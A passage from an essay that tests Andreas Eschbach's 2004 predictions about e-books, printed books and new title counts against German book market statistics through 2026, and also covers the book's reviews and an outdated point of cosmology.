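E-books have taken a larger share of the market in fiction than in other genres. Libri puts fiction at about 88 percent of e-book revenue, while the Börsenverein puts it at 38 percent of printed book sales. By a rough calculation from these shares, e-books account for about an eighth of all spending on fiction and between 1 and 2 percent of spending on other books in the general market. A device that holds hundreds of novels is most useful to people who read them quickly, one after another, while cookbooks and picture books suffer more than novels on a small grey screen.

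Audiobooks have gone digital in the way enthusiasts had expected all books to. In Germany, downloads and streaming made up almost 95 percent of audiobook turnover in 2025. CDs had fallen to 5.3 percent, and their turnover had halved since 2022. Listeners had always needed a device to play audiobooks, and a file sounds the same as a disc. Printed books need no device, so e-book sellers had to persuade readers to buy one.

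That print has survived the e-book does not mean that it is doing well. The Börsenverein's figures for 2020 and 2025 show both losing customers:

| German book market | 2020 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| E-books' share of turnover | 6.0% | 6.3% | +0.3 points |
| E-book buyers | 4.1 million | 3.4 million | −17% |
| Buyers of digital audiobooks | 2.6 million | 4.2 million | +62% |
| Buyers of books in any form | 30.6 million | 25.9 million | −15% |
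| First editions | 69,180 | 52,644 | −24% |
| Total turnover | €9.30 billion | €9.62 billion | +3% |

The number of e-book buyers fell slightly faster than the total number of book buyers, which suggests that e-books were not displacing print. Turnover held up because those who still bought books spent more, but over the longer term it has shrunk by more than a quarter after inflation. The trade took 9.69 billion euros in 2009, slightly more than in 2025, and German consumer prices have risen by roughly 40 percent since 2009.

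The sharpest recent drop was among customers aged 10 to 15. In 2025 the trade lost 30.6 percent of them, and the group's spending fell by 23.8 percent. The Börsenverein's *Reading literacy declining, need for action is growing* (2026) attributes the drop to a steady decline in how well people in Germany read. The association wants more public money and attention for reading, so it has a motive for this diagnosis, but no obvious motive to exaggerate its members' losses. In the first half of 2026, the number of books sold fell another 4.5 percent from the same period in 2025.

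In the passage, Eschbach and the people he was mocking argued about whether screens would replace paper for reading books. Neither side considered that fewer people would buy books at all, which is a more serious threat to the printed book in 2026.

### Record numbers of new titles

Eschbach gives no year or figure for his third claim, but he was right about the direction when he wrote. German publishers brought out about 74,000 first editions in 2004 and about 86,000 in 2007. The number peaked that year, when the Rowohlt edition and the Kindle also came out.

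The number has since dropped by almost 40 percent, to 52,644 in 2025, including a fall of almost a tenth from 2024 to 2025. The Börsenverein attributes this to publishers planning cautiously in uncertain times. Publishers also have less reason to put out new titles than they once did, because the share of book sales that comes from new titles fell from 51 percent in 2015 to 43 percent in 2025.

The record number of new titles did not last, but Eschbach never said it would. A count of new titles is a poor sign of the book's health, though he uses it as one. Between 2020 and 2025, German publishers cut first editions by 24 percent while the trade's turnover rose by 3 percent. Publishers can also bring out more titles because each one sells less, hoping that one will do well.

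The count also leaves out much of what people now publish, because it covers only publishing houses. Anyone can upload a novel to Amazon and sell it as an e-book the next day. In 2023 Amazon limited its self-publishing authors to three new titles a day, which gives some idea of the volume. If every self-published file counted as a new title, the record might well still be rising, mainly because of e-books.

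### The book's other subjects and its reception

The publisher's sample contains no forecasts about computers in general, connected homes or surveillance. Nanorobots, cloning, oil and climate appear only as questions in the audiobook's description. The internet comes up in the story of Sollog as a place where a fraud could alter his own record, but this is an observation about 2004, not a forecast.

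Nicole Rensmann reviewed the book when it came out, in issue 16 of the magazine *phantastisch!*, according to the contents list on Margins (2004), a website for readers. The same issue carried the first of Eschbach's workshop notes on writing.

Two anonymous listeners disagreed sharply about the audiobook. One, on Skoobe, thought that nearly all of Eschbach's predictions had come true and that much of the rest was on its way to doing so. The other, on Audible, gave the recording two stars out of five overall and one for content. This reviewer called Eschbach a gifted writer but said he treated every topic with a layman's knowledge and offered no insights of his own.

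The passage on e-books does little to support an admirer's case for Eschbach's forecasts. Print did survive, as he implied, but he declared the e-book finished, and it came back within a few years. His undated sentence on AI doesn't support the case either.

Eschbach's treatment of the e-book is superficial, with only two sentences and no figures. The critic's complaint about outdated science is also fair when applied to the astronomy in the same chapter. Eschbach gives equal weight to the views that the universe will collapse again and that it will expand forever. But in 1998 two teams observing distant exploding stars had found that the expansion is speeding up, and by 2004 most cosmologists no longer expected a collapse. Since 2024 a large survey of galaxies has produced hints that the force behind the acceleration may be weakening, which makes a collapse conceivable again, but Eschbach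 could not have known that.
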